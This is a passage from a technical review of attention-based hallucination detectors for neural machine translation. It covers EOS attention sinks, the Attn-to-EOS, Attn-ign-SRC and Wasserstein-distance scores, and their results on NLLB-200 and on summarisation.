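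Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, tested the link on a larger scale. They split the output of each cross-attention layer into contributions from each source token and from the prefix. Over 1,000 German–English sentences, the weight on EOS correlated strongly with the prefix's contribution in almost every layer, and most strongly in the last layers, which most detectors use. Part of this correlation is built in, because when the EOS value vector is near zero, any weight EOS takes from other source tokens increases the prefix's share. Still, the correlation confirms that EOS attention measures reliance on the prefix reasonably well. The EOS value vectors were also very short in M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages.

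The choice of sink depends partly on chance. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained five models with the same design and training data but different random starts, and one of them used the final punctuation mark as its sink. That model would probably have had low Attn-to-EOS scores even when it relied entirely on the prefix, so a threshold tuned on one of the other four could be useless for it.

### How much attention goes to sinks in NLLB-200

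Sinks can take up most of the attention in a widely used translation model. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, by Hillary Mutisya and John Mugane, examines the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences for each of four target languages and added up the cross-attention over all steps, all 12 decoder layers and all 16 heads per layer:

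| Target language | Content tokens | EOS and other special tokens | Punctuation | Language tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Mutisya and Mugane attribute nearly all of the special tokens' share of attention to EOS. In a smaller test with 200 sentences, content tokens received 17–20% of the attention for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, so the pattern isn't specific to African languages or to languages with little training data. These were ordinary sentences, not suspected hallucinations. If the last layer resembles the average of all layers, a detector that flags any translation with more than half of its attention on EOS would flag most of this model's output.

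Mutisya and Mugane also favour the no-op explanation, but they support it only with attention weights, which can't distinguish a no-op from a sink that passes on information. The short EOS vectors in M2M make their explanation plausible. They also argue that EOS attracts attention because it is in every sentence. That can't be the whole reason, because the source-language tag is also in every sentence and receives only about 2% of the attention. They suggest that the two tokens differ because EOS comes at the end of the sentence.

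Some of the paper's numbers conflict. A later passage gives the content tokens' share as 30–35%, although the table it cites gives 9–17%, and another passage gives the language tags' share as 40–45% instead of 1.5–2%. The table is more credible, since its shares add up to 100% for each language and match the totals in the abstract. The reported entropies of 6.50 to 6.89 bits are also too high for the usual definition, because the sources average 22.4 tokens, which limits the average entropy to about 4.5 bits. The main finding doesn't depend on these numbers, but the discrepancies are a reason not to use the paper's entropies as reference values.

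### Removing the sinks

Their remedy is content-only filtering. It sets the weights on special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero, then divides each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights:

α*ₜⱼ = αₜⱼ mⱼ / Σᵢ αₜᵢ mᵢ

Here mⱼ is 1 for a content token and 0 otherwise. For the invented matrices, this is the same as removing the EOS column. As shown earlier, removing it makes C look almost exactly like A and leaves B evenly spread.

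There is good evidence that the remaining weights are meaningful in real models too. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on EOS and final punctuation, the error rate of their word alignments fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. The method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which takes the lengths of the vectors into account, gave 41.4%. So in this model, ignoring the sinks worked at least as well as measuring how much each token contributed.

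The order of filtering and averaging matters, however. Mutisya and Mugane filter each head separately and then average. Suppose seven of a layer's eight heads are idle, with 0.94 on EOS and 0.015 on each of four words, and the eighth has the weights of matrix A. Averaging first gives 0.83 on EOS, much like C, and filtering then gives the right word 66% of the remaining weight. Filtering first raises each word's share in the idle heads to 25%, so the right word has only 32% after averaging. Averaging first seems better for detection, because idle heads then have little influence on the result.

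Filtering also discards the amount of attention on EOS, which could be informative, and magnifies the remaining weights. If a row has only 0.02 of its attention on content words, the filter multiplies those weights by 50. Mutisya and Mugane did not test whether filtering improves hallucination detection, so the case for using it in a detector rests on the mechanism and the better word alignments.

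### When EOS attention is still informative

An Attn-to-EOS score of 0.90 can be interpreted only relative to the model's normal scores. It would be very unusual if matrix B came from the model behind A, whose good translation scores 0.05, but only slightly above normal if B came from the model behind C. A more sensible detector would therefore record the scores of many good translations by the same model and flag outputs far outside their usual range. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues apply this idea to the whole distribution of attention. The normal range should probably also be specific to the target language, since content tokens in NLLB-200 received almost twice as much attention for Swahili as for Luo.

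Averaging over the translation also hides how EOS attention varies between tokens. A sentence whose EOS weights alternate between 0.95 and 0.25 has the same score, 0.60, as one with 0.60 in every row. The first could be a good translation in which the model predicted prepositions from the prefix and nouns from the source. High EOS attention is more suspicious when it continues through numbers, verbs and other words that normally need the source, so a detector might do better by averaging only over those rows.

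Even constant EOS attention can be harmless if the remaining attention moves from word to word, as it does in C. One way to measure the movement is the gap between the entropy of the averaged attention and the average row entropy, now with and without the EOS column:

| Matrix | Attn-to-EOS | Gap with EOS | Gap without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good translation) | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| B (detached hallucination) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
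| C (good translation, model with a sink) | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

When EOS is excluded, C clearly groups with the good translations. High EOS attention with a gap near zero is therefore a much better reason to suspect a translation than high EOS attention alone.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues also suggest that lack of movement matters more than EOS. They estimated how much each source token contributed to a translation by tracing the model's predictions back through its layers, which takes more into account than attention weights do. EOS supplied 11.2% of the source's contribution in the original translations and 10.8% in the hallucinations that followed small changes to the source, so its share did not help tell them apart. The pattern of contributions stayed much more constant from step to step in hallucinations, by 3.16 standard deviations in repetitive ones and 2.16 in fluent ones.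 Plain attention weights showed this only in repetitive hallucinations. Xu and colleagues did not remove EOS before making this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the problem filtering would solve.

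## Source words that receive too little attention

Attention that goes to EOS leaves less for the words of the source sentence. A detector can therefore ignore EOS and count the source words that receive almost no attention over the whole translation. This count has two possible advantages over Attn-to-EOS. It still works if the model's attention gets stuck on a full stop instead of EOS, and it can show that the model skipped part of the source. Bérard and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe used this kind of count in 2019 to clean training data, and later researchers turned it into a hallucination detector.

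### How the Naver filter worked

The team was preparing for a competition in which systems had to translate Reddit comments between English and either French or Japanese. The rules allowed about 41 million French-English sentence pairs from sources other than Reddit.

The French–English models failed in two ways. Some outputs were copies of the French source, because some training pairs had the same text on both sides. Using a language identifier to remove pairs with a side in the wrong language solved this. Other outputs were complete hallucinations, mostly variants of the same phrases from CommonCrawl, a web-crawled corpus that made up only 7.9% of the lines.

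The hallucinations had unusual attention matrices. In the printed example, for "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!", the EOS token receives about 90% of the attention, and most other source tokens receive a total below 0.2 over the entire output. The exclamation mark in the source receives about 0.25, mostly while the model was generating its own exclamation marks. Misaligned pairs produced similar matrices during training, which suggested a way to find the pairs responsible for the hallucinations.

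The team first trained a baseline model on all the unfiltered data. They then ran it over CommonCrawl with forced decoding and extracted the attention matrix of every pair. From these matrices they computed the entropy and the share of French words whose total attention was below 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They chose thresholds by hand, trying to remove most of the misaligned pairs and as few good ones as possible. They don't state the final thresholds or which of these statistics the filter used.

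The baseline had trained on the same pairs it was used to judge, which probably helped. To learn an English sentence unrelated to its French source, a model has to predict each word mostly from the earlier English words, and attending to EOS is a convenient way to ignore the source. A model trained on clean data has less need to learn this for whole sentences, so it might respond differently to a misaligned pair, for example by scattering its attention.

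### What the filter achieved

Bérard and colleagues trained models on six versions of the data and counted hallucinations and French-language outputs on a test set of Reddit comments. The length filter in the table removes pairs with a length ratio above 1.8, or above 1.5 for CommonCrawl.

| CommonCrawl | Filters | Outputs in French | Hallucinations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | None | 126 | 46 | 34.4 |
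| Left out | None | 0 | 12 | 34.8 |
| Left out | Language, length | 0 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Included | Language | 0 | 29 | 37.7 |
| Included | Language, length | 0 | 10 | 39.6 |
| Included | Language, length, attention | 0 | 0 | 38.7 |

The last two rows show that the attention filter eliminated the remaining 10 hallucinations but lowered BLEU by 0.9 points. It removed only 0.5% of the lines, about 200,000 pairs, or roughly 6% of CommonCrawl. The attention filter that Rikters and Fishel used two years earlier removed half of the back-translated data.

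Using the other two filters and leaving out CommonCrawl altogether also gave zero hallucinations, but BLEU was only 35.2. CommonCrawl therefore added 4.4 points after language and length filtering, and 3.5 of them remained after attention filtering. Losing the other 0.9 points seems worthwhile if hallucinations are much worse than ordinary errors. The team evidently agreed, since they used the attention-filtered corpus for their final French–English and English–French systems despite its lower score.

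The drop in BLEU is a little surprising, because removing bad pairs and fixing ten hallucinated sentences should, if anything, raise the score. The filter may have also discarded useful pairs, and some of the drop may be due to chance or details of training. The table has only one BLEU score for each setting, and a baseline later in the paper, which apparently used the same filtered data, scored 39.1 on the same test set instead of 38.7.

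The experiment also does not show how well the attention filter works by itself, because the team tested it only on top of the other two. The length filter, which needs no model, had already reduced the hallucinations from 29 to 10. CommonCrawl was not the only source of hallucinations either. The table in the paper shows 12 remaining after CommonCrawl is excluded, unless the language and length filters are also applied, although Bérard and colleagues write that excluding it removed them all.

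The competition results are little evidence of the attention filter's effect. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, credit the team's data cleaning, including the attention filter, with a gain of more than 5 BLEU points. But the gain of 5.2 points in the table comes from the language and length filters alone, and adding the attention filter reduces it to 4.3. The team's systems had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions, and human judges ranked them first in three. However, Naver Labs Europe's own account, *WMT 2019 Robustness Competition*, attributes the largest improvements to adapting the models to Reddit.

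The team doesn't seem to have relied on the filter afterwards. Later that year, in *Machine Translation of Restaurant Reviews*, Bérard, Calapodescu and colleagues (2019) left CommonCrawl out of a new French–English corpus because its misaligned pairs had caused hallucinations. The new corpus raised BLEU by almost 6 points on restaurant reviews, but it also contained film subtitles and other additions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out CommonCrawl. The following year, in *Naver Labs Europe's Participation in the Robustness, Chat, and Biomedical Tasks*, Bérard, Nikoulina and colleagues (2020) included CommonCrawl in their German–English data. They filtered it by length and language and removed duplicates, but don't mention an attention filter.

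### From a filter to a detector

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took one statistic from the Naver filter and used it to look for hallucinations in a model's own translations. They called it Attn-ign-SRC, for attention ignoring the source. It is the share of source words whose coverage, meaning their total attention over the whole output, is below a cut-off λ:

Attn-ign-SRC = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[Σₜ αₜⱼ < λ], with λ = 0.2

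The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The detector flags a translation when the share of ignored words reaches a second threshold.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also use a cut-off of 0.2 and write that they are following Bérard and colleagues, which is only partly accurate. The original 2019 filter also used three higher cut-offs and entropy, and since its final thresholds are unknown, 0.2 may have played only a small part. The Naver team also applied their statistics to existing pairs under forced decoding, so the filter's good results are not evidence for a cut-off of 0.2 in live translation.

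The three invented matrices show what the cut-off does. In this table, Attn-ign-SRC covers only the four German words:

| Matrix | Total per word | Attn-ign-SRC | Total per word without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good translation) | 0.95 | 0% | 1.00 |
| B (detached hallucination) | 0.10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| C (good translation, model with a sink) | 0.17 | 100% | 1.00 |

A cut-off of 0.2 flags every word in both B and C, so the statistic can't distinguish the hallucination from a good translation by a model with a strong sink. The higher cut-offs in the Naver filter give the same result. A cut-off of 0.15 would separate the two, but only because it happens to fall between these particular totals.

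Removing the EOS column and rescaling the rows worked well for entropy, but it makes Attn-ign-SRC less useful. Every word then has a total of exactly 1.00 in all three matrices, so Attn-ign-SRC is zero for each matrix. In B, the remaining weight is spread evenly, so no word gets less than its share. Attn-ign-SRC can detect a hallucination like B only because the sink takes attention away from the words.

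A weaker sink does less harm. If C had 0.70 on EOS instead of 0.83, with the rest divided in the same proportions, each word would have a total of 0.30 and none would be flagged. A correct translation can therefore have a lot of attention on EOS and still give each source word enough to pass the cut-off. This may help explain why almost all the translations Attn-to-EOS flagged were correct, while Attn-ign-SRC was the best detector after Seq-Logprob. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had expected the two to find the same pattern.

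### Why the cut-off depends on sentence length

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so all the entries together sum to m, the number of target tokens. The column totals must therefore also add up to m:

Σⱼ Σₜ αₜⱼ = m

The average total attention per source token is m/n, so it rises as the output gets longer, while the cut-off stays at 0.2.

The effect is easier to see with EOS separated out. If EOS receives a share s of all attention, the other n − 1 source tokens have an average total of

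(1 − s) × m / (n − 1)

This is 0.10 for B and 0.17 for C, as in the table. The average falls below 0.2 once the EOS share exceeds a limit that depends on the length ratio:

| Target tokens per source token, not counting source EOS | EOS share above which the average total is below 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 87% |
| 2 | 90% |

A model that normally puts 75% of its attention on EOS would therefore look fine on translations the same length as their sources but suspicious on translations half as long. The problem is worse for NLLB-200, whose special tokens received 78–87% of the attention in ordinary translations. If its last layer is similar to its average layer, the typical source word in a good translation of equal length would receive attention close to or below the cut-off.

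Length can also hide a hallucination. Matrix B covers only the first few words of a typical hotel review. The full sentence "The staff were very friendly and helpful." has eight tokens, counting the full stop. If all eight rows look like those in B, each German word receives a total attention of 8 × 0.025 = 0.20, which is no longer below the cut-off. Attn-ign-SRC drops from 100% to zero, although the translation is just as detached from the source.

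The cut-off should be especially likely to miss runaway repetition, since every repeated phrase adds more attention to the totals. This fits the results of Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, who found that Attn-ign-SRC had an AUROC of about 0.60 on oscillatory hallucinations and 0.96 on fully detached ones. They don't report output lengths, though, so length is only a possible explanation.

The way the model splits words into tokens has a similar effect. *Machine Translation of Restaurant Reviews* gives the example of the French word *honte* ("disgrace"), which is one token in lower case but three in capitals (H, ON and TE). Suppose the word receives a total attention of 0.45. As one token it is not counted as ignored, but if its three pieces get 0.15 each, Attn-ign-SRC counts three ignored tokens. The model in this example translated the capitalised word badly, as "HONEY", but the score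 would have risen even if the translation had been right. Bérard and colleagues describe their original filter in terms of French words, so it may have added the pieces together, but the later formula has one term per column of the matrix and so counts tokens.

Splitting target words into more pieces has the opposite effect, because it adds rows to the attention matrix and so raises every source word's total attention. A cut-off that suits French to English may therefore be too low for a target language whose long words are split into many pieces.

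A simple correction is to compare each total with 0.2 × m/n instead of 0.2. This raises the cut-off for the eight-token version of B to 0.32, so it is flagged again. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues divide by the output length in the new statistic they propose, but not in their formula for Attn-ign-SRC. But the correction doesn't solve the problem of sinks. Matrix C's cut-off falls to 0.16, which its words pass only narrowly, with totals of 0.17 each. With 0.85 on EOS instead of 0.83, each word would have 0.15 and all four would be flagged.

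This problem probably affected the original filter less, because the team combined it with the length filter, which left only CommonCrawl pairs with a length ratio of at most 1.5. A live system has no such limit, and abnormal length is a common symptom of the errors the detector is meant to find.

### Omissions, punctuation and words with no counterpart

A source word can receive too little attention because the model left it out of the translation. Suppose the model translates *Die Katze schläft heute* as "The cat sleeps", and the attention weights are the first three rows of matrix A. *Heute* ("today") receives a total attention of 0.15 and is flagged, while the other three words receive 0.90 each, so Attn-ign-SRC is 25%. If the model writes only "The cat", the score is 50%.

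Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found this in real translations. Some of the attention matrices that Attn-ign-SRC flagged were mostly diagonal, meaning attention moved through the source in order, and these typically belonged to incomplete translations. Attn-ign-SRC was by far the best of the methods they compared at detecting omissions.

Work with a different measure supports the idea that unused source words reveal omissions. Dale and colleagues scored translations by how much, on average, each source token contributed to the output, which they estimated by tracing information through the network, not from attention weights. Across 18 translation directions, this was the best method for finding omissions in translations without hallucinations. So the principle behind Attn-ign-SRC seems sound for omissions, even if raw attention is a crude way to apply it.

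Other matrices that Attn-ign-SRC flagged had most of their attention on punctuation or other uninformative tokens. Attn-to-EOS would miss these, which matters because some models use the final punctuation mark as their sink. Attn-ign-SRC can be computed without knowing which token is the sink, but it doesn't distinguish hallucination from a strong sink.

Some source words get little attention because the target language doesn't need them. In the French question *Est-ce que tu viens ?* ("Are you coming?"), *est-ce que* only marks the sentence as a question, which English does with word order. A good translation could easily leave two or three of these tokens below the cut-off. In a short sentence that is a large share of the words, so short questions and idioms are likely to produce false alarms.

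In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the original translations, so hallucinating models don't always ignore the source as a whole. The number of source words the model uses may matter more. If attention stays on a few source positions from the first step, as *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* describes, the other words necessarily have low attention totals. Attn-ign-SRC could then detect the hallucination even if those few positions hold ordinary words and EOS gets little attention.

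Because omissions are more common than hallucinations, they may well account for most of the real errors that Attn-ign-SRC flags. Dale and colleagues selected their data to contain many errors, and in every translation direction at least 17% of translations had omissions and at least 3% had hallucinations. Flagging omissions may not be a problem when cleaning a corpus, since a pair with half its content missing is also bad training data. A hallucination alarm could separate the two by checking whether the attention changes from row to row. The gap between the entropy of the averaged attention and the average row entropy is 0.61 for "The cat sleeps", the translation that omits "today", and zero for the hallucination in matrix B.

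## Distance from the attention of good translations

The entropy scores, Attn-to-EOS and Attn-ign-SRC are each based on a guess about what a hallucination's attention looks like, such as heavy weight on EOS or many ignored source words. The guess fails when a good translation has the same pattern, as matrix C does, or when a hallucination lacks it. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues expected the attention of hallucinations to differ measurably from that of good translations, because the source supports only the good translations, but they did not specify how it would differ. Their detector measures how unusual a translation's attention is. This requires a measure of distance between two sets of attention weights, but no labelled hallucinations.

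### The least work needed to turn one distribution into another

They took their measure from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as cheaply as possible. Attention weights can be pictured as piles of sand, one on each source token, with a total weight of 1. Turning one arrangement of piles into another takes work, which is the amount of sand moved multiplied by the cost of moving it. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions μ and ν is the least work that will do the job:

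W(μ, ν) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ c(i, j)

Here γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from token i to token j, and c(i, j) is the cost per unit. The minimum is over all plans that start with μ and end with ν.

The distance depends on how the cost of moving attention weight is defined. With a 0/1 cost, moving a unit of weight to any other token costs 1. With a position-based cost, it costs the number of positions the weight moves. For example, if three tokens have the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), changing them to (0.5, 0, 0.5) means moving 0.5 by one position, which costs 0.5 under either definition. Changing them to (0, 0.5, 0.5) means moving 0.5 by two positions, which costs 0.5 with the 0/1 cost and 1.0 with the position-based cost.

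Guerreiro and colleagues apply this to the averaged attention of the last decoder layer, the mean weight ᾱⱼ of each source token.

### Wass-to-Unif

The simpler of their two basic scores, Wass-to-Unif, is the distance between the averaged attention and a uniform distribution, which gives every source token the same weight, 1/n. With the 0/1 cost, no search for the best plan is necessary, because the distance is half the summed absolute difference:

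Wass-to-Unif = ½ Σⱼ |ᾱⱼ − 1/n|

The half is there because every unit moved is counted twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A high score means that a few source tokens receive most of the attention. For the invented matrices, 1/n is 0.20:

| Matrix | Mean weight on each German word | Mean weight on EOS | Wass-to-Unif |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good translation) | 0.2375 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
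| B (detached hallucination) | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C (good translation, model with a sink) | 0.0425 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The score separates A from B but puts C close to B. When EOS is the only token with more than an equal share of attention, as in B and C, Wass-to-Unif equals Attn-to-EOS minus 1/n, so it has the same problem with EOS sinks as Attn-to-EOS.

Unlike Attn-to-EOS, it reacts to attention concentrated on any token. That may be why it had an AUROC of 0.96 on fully detached hallucinations in the German–English data of Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, where most of the translations Attn-to-EOS flagged were correct.

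### Wass-to-Data

Uniform attention is an arbitrary standard, since no translation model has to spread its attention evenly to translate well. Wass-to-Data replaces it with the attention of good translations by the same model. Guerreiro and colleagues translated a large set of held-out sentences, kept the 250,000 translations with the best scores on COMET, an automatic quality measure, and stored the averaged attention of each. To score a new translation, the detector then does the following:

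1. It computes the averaged attention of the new translation.
2. It selects stored translations whose length is within 10% of the new one's, taking a random 1,000 if there are more.
3. It computes the Wasserstein distance to each of them, using the position-based cost.
4. It averages the four smallest distances.

Good translations differ a lot from one another, so a new translation needs only four close matches among them to get a low score from the detector.

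The matrices show how this could clear C. Suppose the stored translations all have the averaged attention of A, or all have that of C. The distances, in token positions, would be:

| New translation | References like A | References like C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.95 |
| B | 2.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 1.95 | 0 |

The model that produced C has references like C, so its good translation scores 0. The sink is normal for this model, so it no longer raises the score. Comparison with uniform attention can't account for what is normal for each model, because the uniform distribution is the same for all of them.

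However, a method that doesn't flag C may still fail to flag B. If the model that produced C had produced B, the distance would be only 0.18, which could easily be within the normal variation among good translations. If it had produced A, whose attention matches the words almost perfectly, the distance would be more than ten times as large. The score measures how unusual the attention is, and a good translation can have unusual attention.

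Guerreiro and colleagues varied the design to see which parts mattered, using all types of hallucination together:

| Version of Wass-to-Data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| As described above | 0.842 |
| No length filter | 0.807 |
| 0/1 cost | 0.818 |
| At most 100 references per translation | 0.830 |
| Average of the 32 smallest distances | 0.832 |
| References of any quality | 0.833 |
| Human translations as references, read by forced decoding | 0.840 |

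The quality of the reference translations matters surprisingly little. Most of a model's translations aren't hallucinations, and even its ordinary bad translations seem to have fairly normal attention. A user without a good quality measure for a language could probably skip filtering the references.

The length filter matters most, and it probably explains much of the method's success with runaway repetition. It selects good translations for comparison by their own length and ignores the length of their sources. If a model turns a 5-token source into 40 tokens of repeated phrases, the detector compares the result with good translations of about 40 tokens, whose sources are mostly about as long. When attention is spread evenly over a 5-token source and a 40-token source, the distance between the two distributions is 17.5 positions. A translation with an abnormal length for its source therefore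 gets a high score even if its attention is otherwise normal.

### Combining the two

The scores suit different errors. On fully detached hallucinations, Wass-to-Unif had an AUROC of 0.96 and Wass-to-Data 0.88. On oscillatory ones, Wass-to-Unif fell to 0.70 while Wass-to-Data stayed at 0.88. Wass-Combo uses them in two stages:

- If Wass-to-Unif is above a very high threshold, the final score is Wass-to-Unif, rescaled to the range of Wass-to-Data.
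- Otherwise, the final score is Wass-to-Data.

The first rule flags only translations with extremely concentrated attention, which include many fully detached outputs. The second stage compares the rest with good translations. A weighted average of the two scores did not beat Wass-to-Data alone at any weight tested, but the two-stage version raised the overall AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87, the best result in that study among detectors that use only the translation model. The first stage, Wass-to-Unif, took less than half a second to score all 3,415 annotated translations on ordinary processors, compared with about four minutes for Wass-to-Data.

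The same pattern appeared in two other language pairs. Wass-to-Unif did better in Romanian–English (0.99 against 0.97), where almost all the hallucinations were fully detached, and Wass-to-Data did better in Nepali–English (0.90 against 0.81), where almost all were oscillatory. The Nepali–English result is based on only 30 hallucinations, which the researchers identified by very low quality ratings, so it is less precise than it looks.

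Wass-Combo misses some severe errors because the model's attention is normal when it makes them. When the model copies the source sentence without translating it, the attention moves along the source word by word, much as in a good translation. A simple comparison of the source and the output would catch these cases. The detector also misses mild repetitions (oscillatory hallucinations), such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design", where most of the sentence is a real translation. More than 90% of the oscillatory hallucinations it missed were too mild to be flagged by a separate test that counts repeated phrases.

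### When a model's normal attention looks like a hallucination

Comparing attention with that of a model's own good translations does not solve the problem of sinks, because it fails on NLLB-200, which normally puts most of its attention on EOS. Dale and colleagues collected about 600,000 reference translations for each of 18 translation directions and computed the scores on the HalOmi data. The average AUROC for hallucinations was 0.49 for Wass-to-Unif and 0.53 for both Wass-to-Data and Wass-Combo, which is close to guessing. A programming error is unlikely to be the reason, because their code came within two points of the original results on the original data.

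The language pairs can't fully explain the failure either. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists results by direction, ranging from 0.36 for English–Arabic to 0.65 for several pairs, including German–English. The drop from the 2023 results may partly reflect harder data, since HalOmi also includes hallucinations of only one or two words. But other methods did much better on the same sentences.

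Dale and colleagues suspected that the EOS sink, which took about 75% of the attention on most heads, was the problem. But removing EOS and rescaling the other weights changed little, with scores from 0.51 to 0.55. The invented matrices suggest a reason, as they did for Attn-ign-SRC. Without EOS, the four German words receive equal average attention in A, B and C, so all three matrices are at distance zero from uniform attention and from one another. B still differs in that its attention does not move from word to word, but averaging the rows discards this difference.

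Wass-to-Data was more useful for detecting omissions on NLLB-200, with an AUROC of 0.71. This makes sense because leaving out part of the source shifts attention weight away from those positions, and the shift remains visible after averaging.

Huang and colleagues used optimal transport without attention. Their detector takes word vectors from a separate multilingual model and transports weight between the source words and the translated words, treating words with similar vectors as closer together. It adds a "null" word at a medium distance from all the others, so a translated word with no good match in the source can send its weight there. The more weight goes to the null word, the more suspicious the translation is. This detector had an average AUROC of 0.79 on HalOmi, compared with 0.53 for the attention-based one, which suggests that the weakness on NLLB-200 comes from the attention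 weights and the averaging, not from optimal transport itself.

### The signal in each decoder layer

The 2023 detectors use only the last layer. In June 2026, Mariia Onyshchuk, Maksym-Vasyl Tarnavskyi and Marta Sumyk extended the analysis to all six layers of the same German–English model in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*. They number the layers from L0 to L5, so L2 is the third and L5 the last. Their AUROC values differ greatly by layer and by type of hallucination:

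| Type | Wass-to-Unif, best layer | Wass-to-Unif, last layer | Wass-to-Unif, all layers | Wass-to-Data, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.946 (L2) | 0.750 | 0.937 | 0.801 |
| Strongly detached | 0.672 | 0.461 | 0.629 | 0.770 |
| Oscillatory | 0.667 | 0.374 | 0.568 | 0.790 |

The score detected fully detached hallucinations well from L1 to L4 but was close to guessing at L0 (0.584). At the last layer, its performance fell below 0.5 for the two milder types, so typical hallucinations of those types looked less suspicious than other translations.

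It would be easy to conclude that Guerreiro and colleagues chose the worst possible layer, but their Wass-to-Unif reached 0.96 on fully detached hallucinations at that same layer. The two studies use the same name for different calculations. The 2023 version averages the rows first and then measures the distance from uniform attention with the 0/1 cost. The 2026 version measures the distance for each row separately, with the position-based cost, and then averages the distances. Applied to the invented matrices, with distances in token positions for the 2026 version, they give:

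| Matrix | Wass-to-Unif, 2023 version | Wass-to-Unif, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| B | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.63 | 1.58 |

B scores almost five times as high as A in the 2023 version, but only about one and a half times as high in the 2026 version, because each attention row of a good translation is also concentrated, though on a different word each time. The position-based cost also makes the distance depend on where the weight falls. For five tokens, putting all the weight on the middle one gives a distance of 1.2, while putting it all on EOS at the end gives 2.0. With the 0/1 cost, both distances are 0.8.

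The change in calculation probably explains much of the poor result at the last layer. In that layer, attention is highly concentrated in each row for good and bad translations alike, with a mean distance of 0.338 for hallucinations and 0.328 for the comparison group. Wass-to-Data, which averages the rows first in both studies, did not drop sharply in performance at the last layer, and its AUROC for oscillatory hallucinations stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 in every layer. The layer results are therefore a good reason to try the middle layers, especially for row-by-row scores, but they don't show that the last layer is the wrong choice for the 2023 detector.

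The paper's methods section wrongly states that low concentration, meaning attention close to uniform, flags a potential hallucination. In the measurements, hallucinations had a higher mean distance from uniform attention, and the paper's later discussion is consistent with this. A detector that followed the stated rule would have an AUROC of 0.063 instead of 0.937 on fully detached hallucinations.

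The comparison group is also flawed, because at least 834 of its 2,882 translations must contain ordinary translation errors. Onyshchuk and colleagues call all 2,882 "confirmed-correct", but the data set's annotators judged only 2,048 to be correct. This probably doesn't change the main pattern, since the quality of the references had little effect on Wass-to-Data.

### Returning to the same source position

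Onyshchuk and colleagues also introduced routing consistency, which ignores how concentrated the attention is and records only where it is highest. For each row, it finds the source position with the most weight. It then calculates what share of the rows each position wins, p̂ⱼ, and takes the negative entropy of these shares:

routing consistency = Σⱼ p̂ⱼ log p̂ⱼ

The final score is the average over all layers. It is 0 if the same position has the largest weight in every row, and it becomes more negative as that position varies between rows. Matrix A, where a different word has the largest weight in each of the four rows, scores −1.39.

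This score detected fully detached hallucinations better than any other single score, with an AUROC of 0.957. The routing consistency of these hallucinations was close to 0 in every layer, so the decoder kept returning to the same source position whatever it wrote. In the comparison group, the average at L2 was −1.77, equivalent to about six positions each receiving the most attention equally often. The score was much weaker for strongly detached hallucinations (0.672) and close to chance for oscillatory ones (0.508), perhaps because a decoder that repeats a phrase can still cycle through several source words.

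A strong sink would also make routing consistency fail. EOS receives the most attention in every row of both B and C, so both score 0. Excluding EOS would restore C to −1.39, but it would leave the four words in B tied, and in a real model tiny differences would decide which word ranked first. The method worked on this German–English model because the most-attended token evidently varies across rows in its good translations, at least in the middle layers. It is worth checking that this also holds for a model like NLLB-200 before using the method on it.

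In translations overall, attention moved quickly between source positions for roughly the first quarter of the output, then moved less and became more concentrated. In hallucinations, attention was concentrated and fairly static from the first step. A detector could in principle flag a hallucination before the translation is finished, although Onyshchuk and colleagues did not build one. These patterns are averages over many sentences, and a correct translation may also begin with a few words that depend little on the source.

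### Why the method transfers poorly to summaries

Encoder-decoder summarisation models also have cross-attention, so the same scores can be computed for a summary and its source article. Onyshchuk and colleagues tried this with T5-base, a general text-to-text model, to find summaries that misreport their source. They used 558 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 558 from XSum, which contains very short, freely worded news summaries. Because 89.8% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were faithful, a detector could reach 89.8% accuracy by never flagging anything. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, for which guessing gives 50%.

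The attention-based detector reached 57.2% on CNN and Daily Mail and 57.6% on XSum. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a source, reached 69.9% and 74.3%. The detector's small advantage over guessing is probably overstated, because the researchers chose its threshold on the same summaries they tested it on. A simple classifier trained on the attention scores from CNN and Daily Mail reached only 44.2% on XSum.

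Their explanation is that attention can reveal when the model fails to retrieve information from the source, but not when it misuses information it did retrieve. For example, if an article reports that a company cut 300 jobs in Leeds and the summary says that it created 300 jobs there, the decoder may have attended to exactly the right words and still got the fact wrong. Fully detached translations are mostly retrieval failures, which fits the much better results on them.

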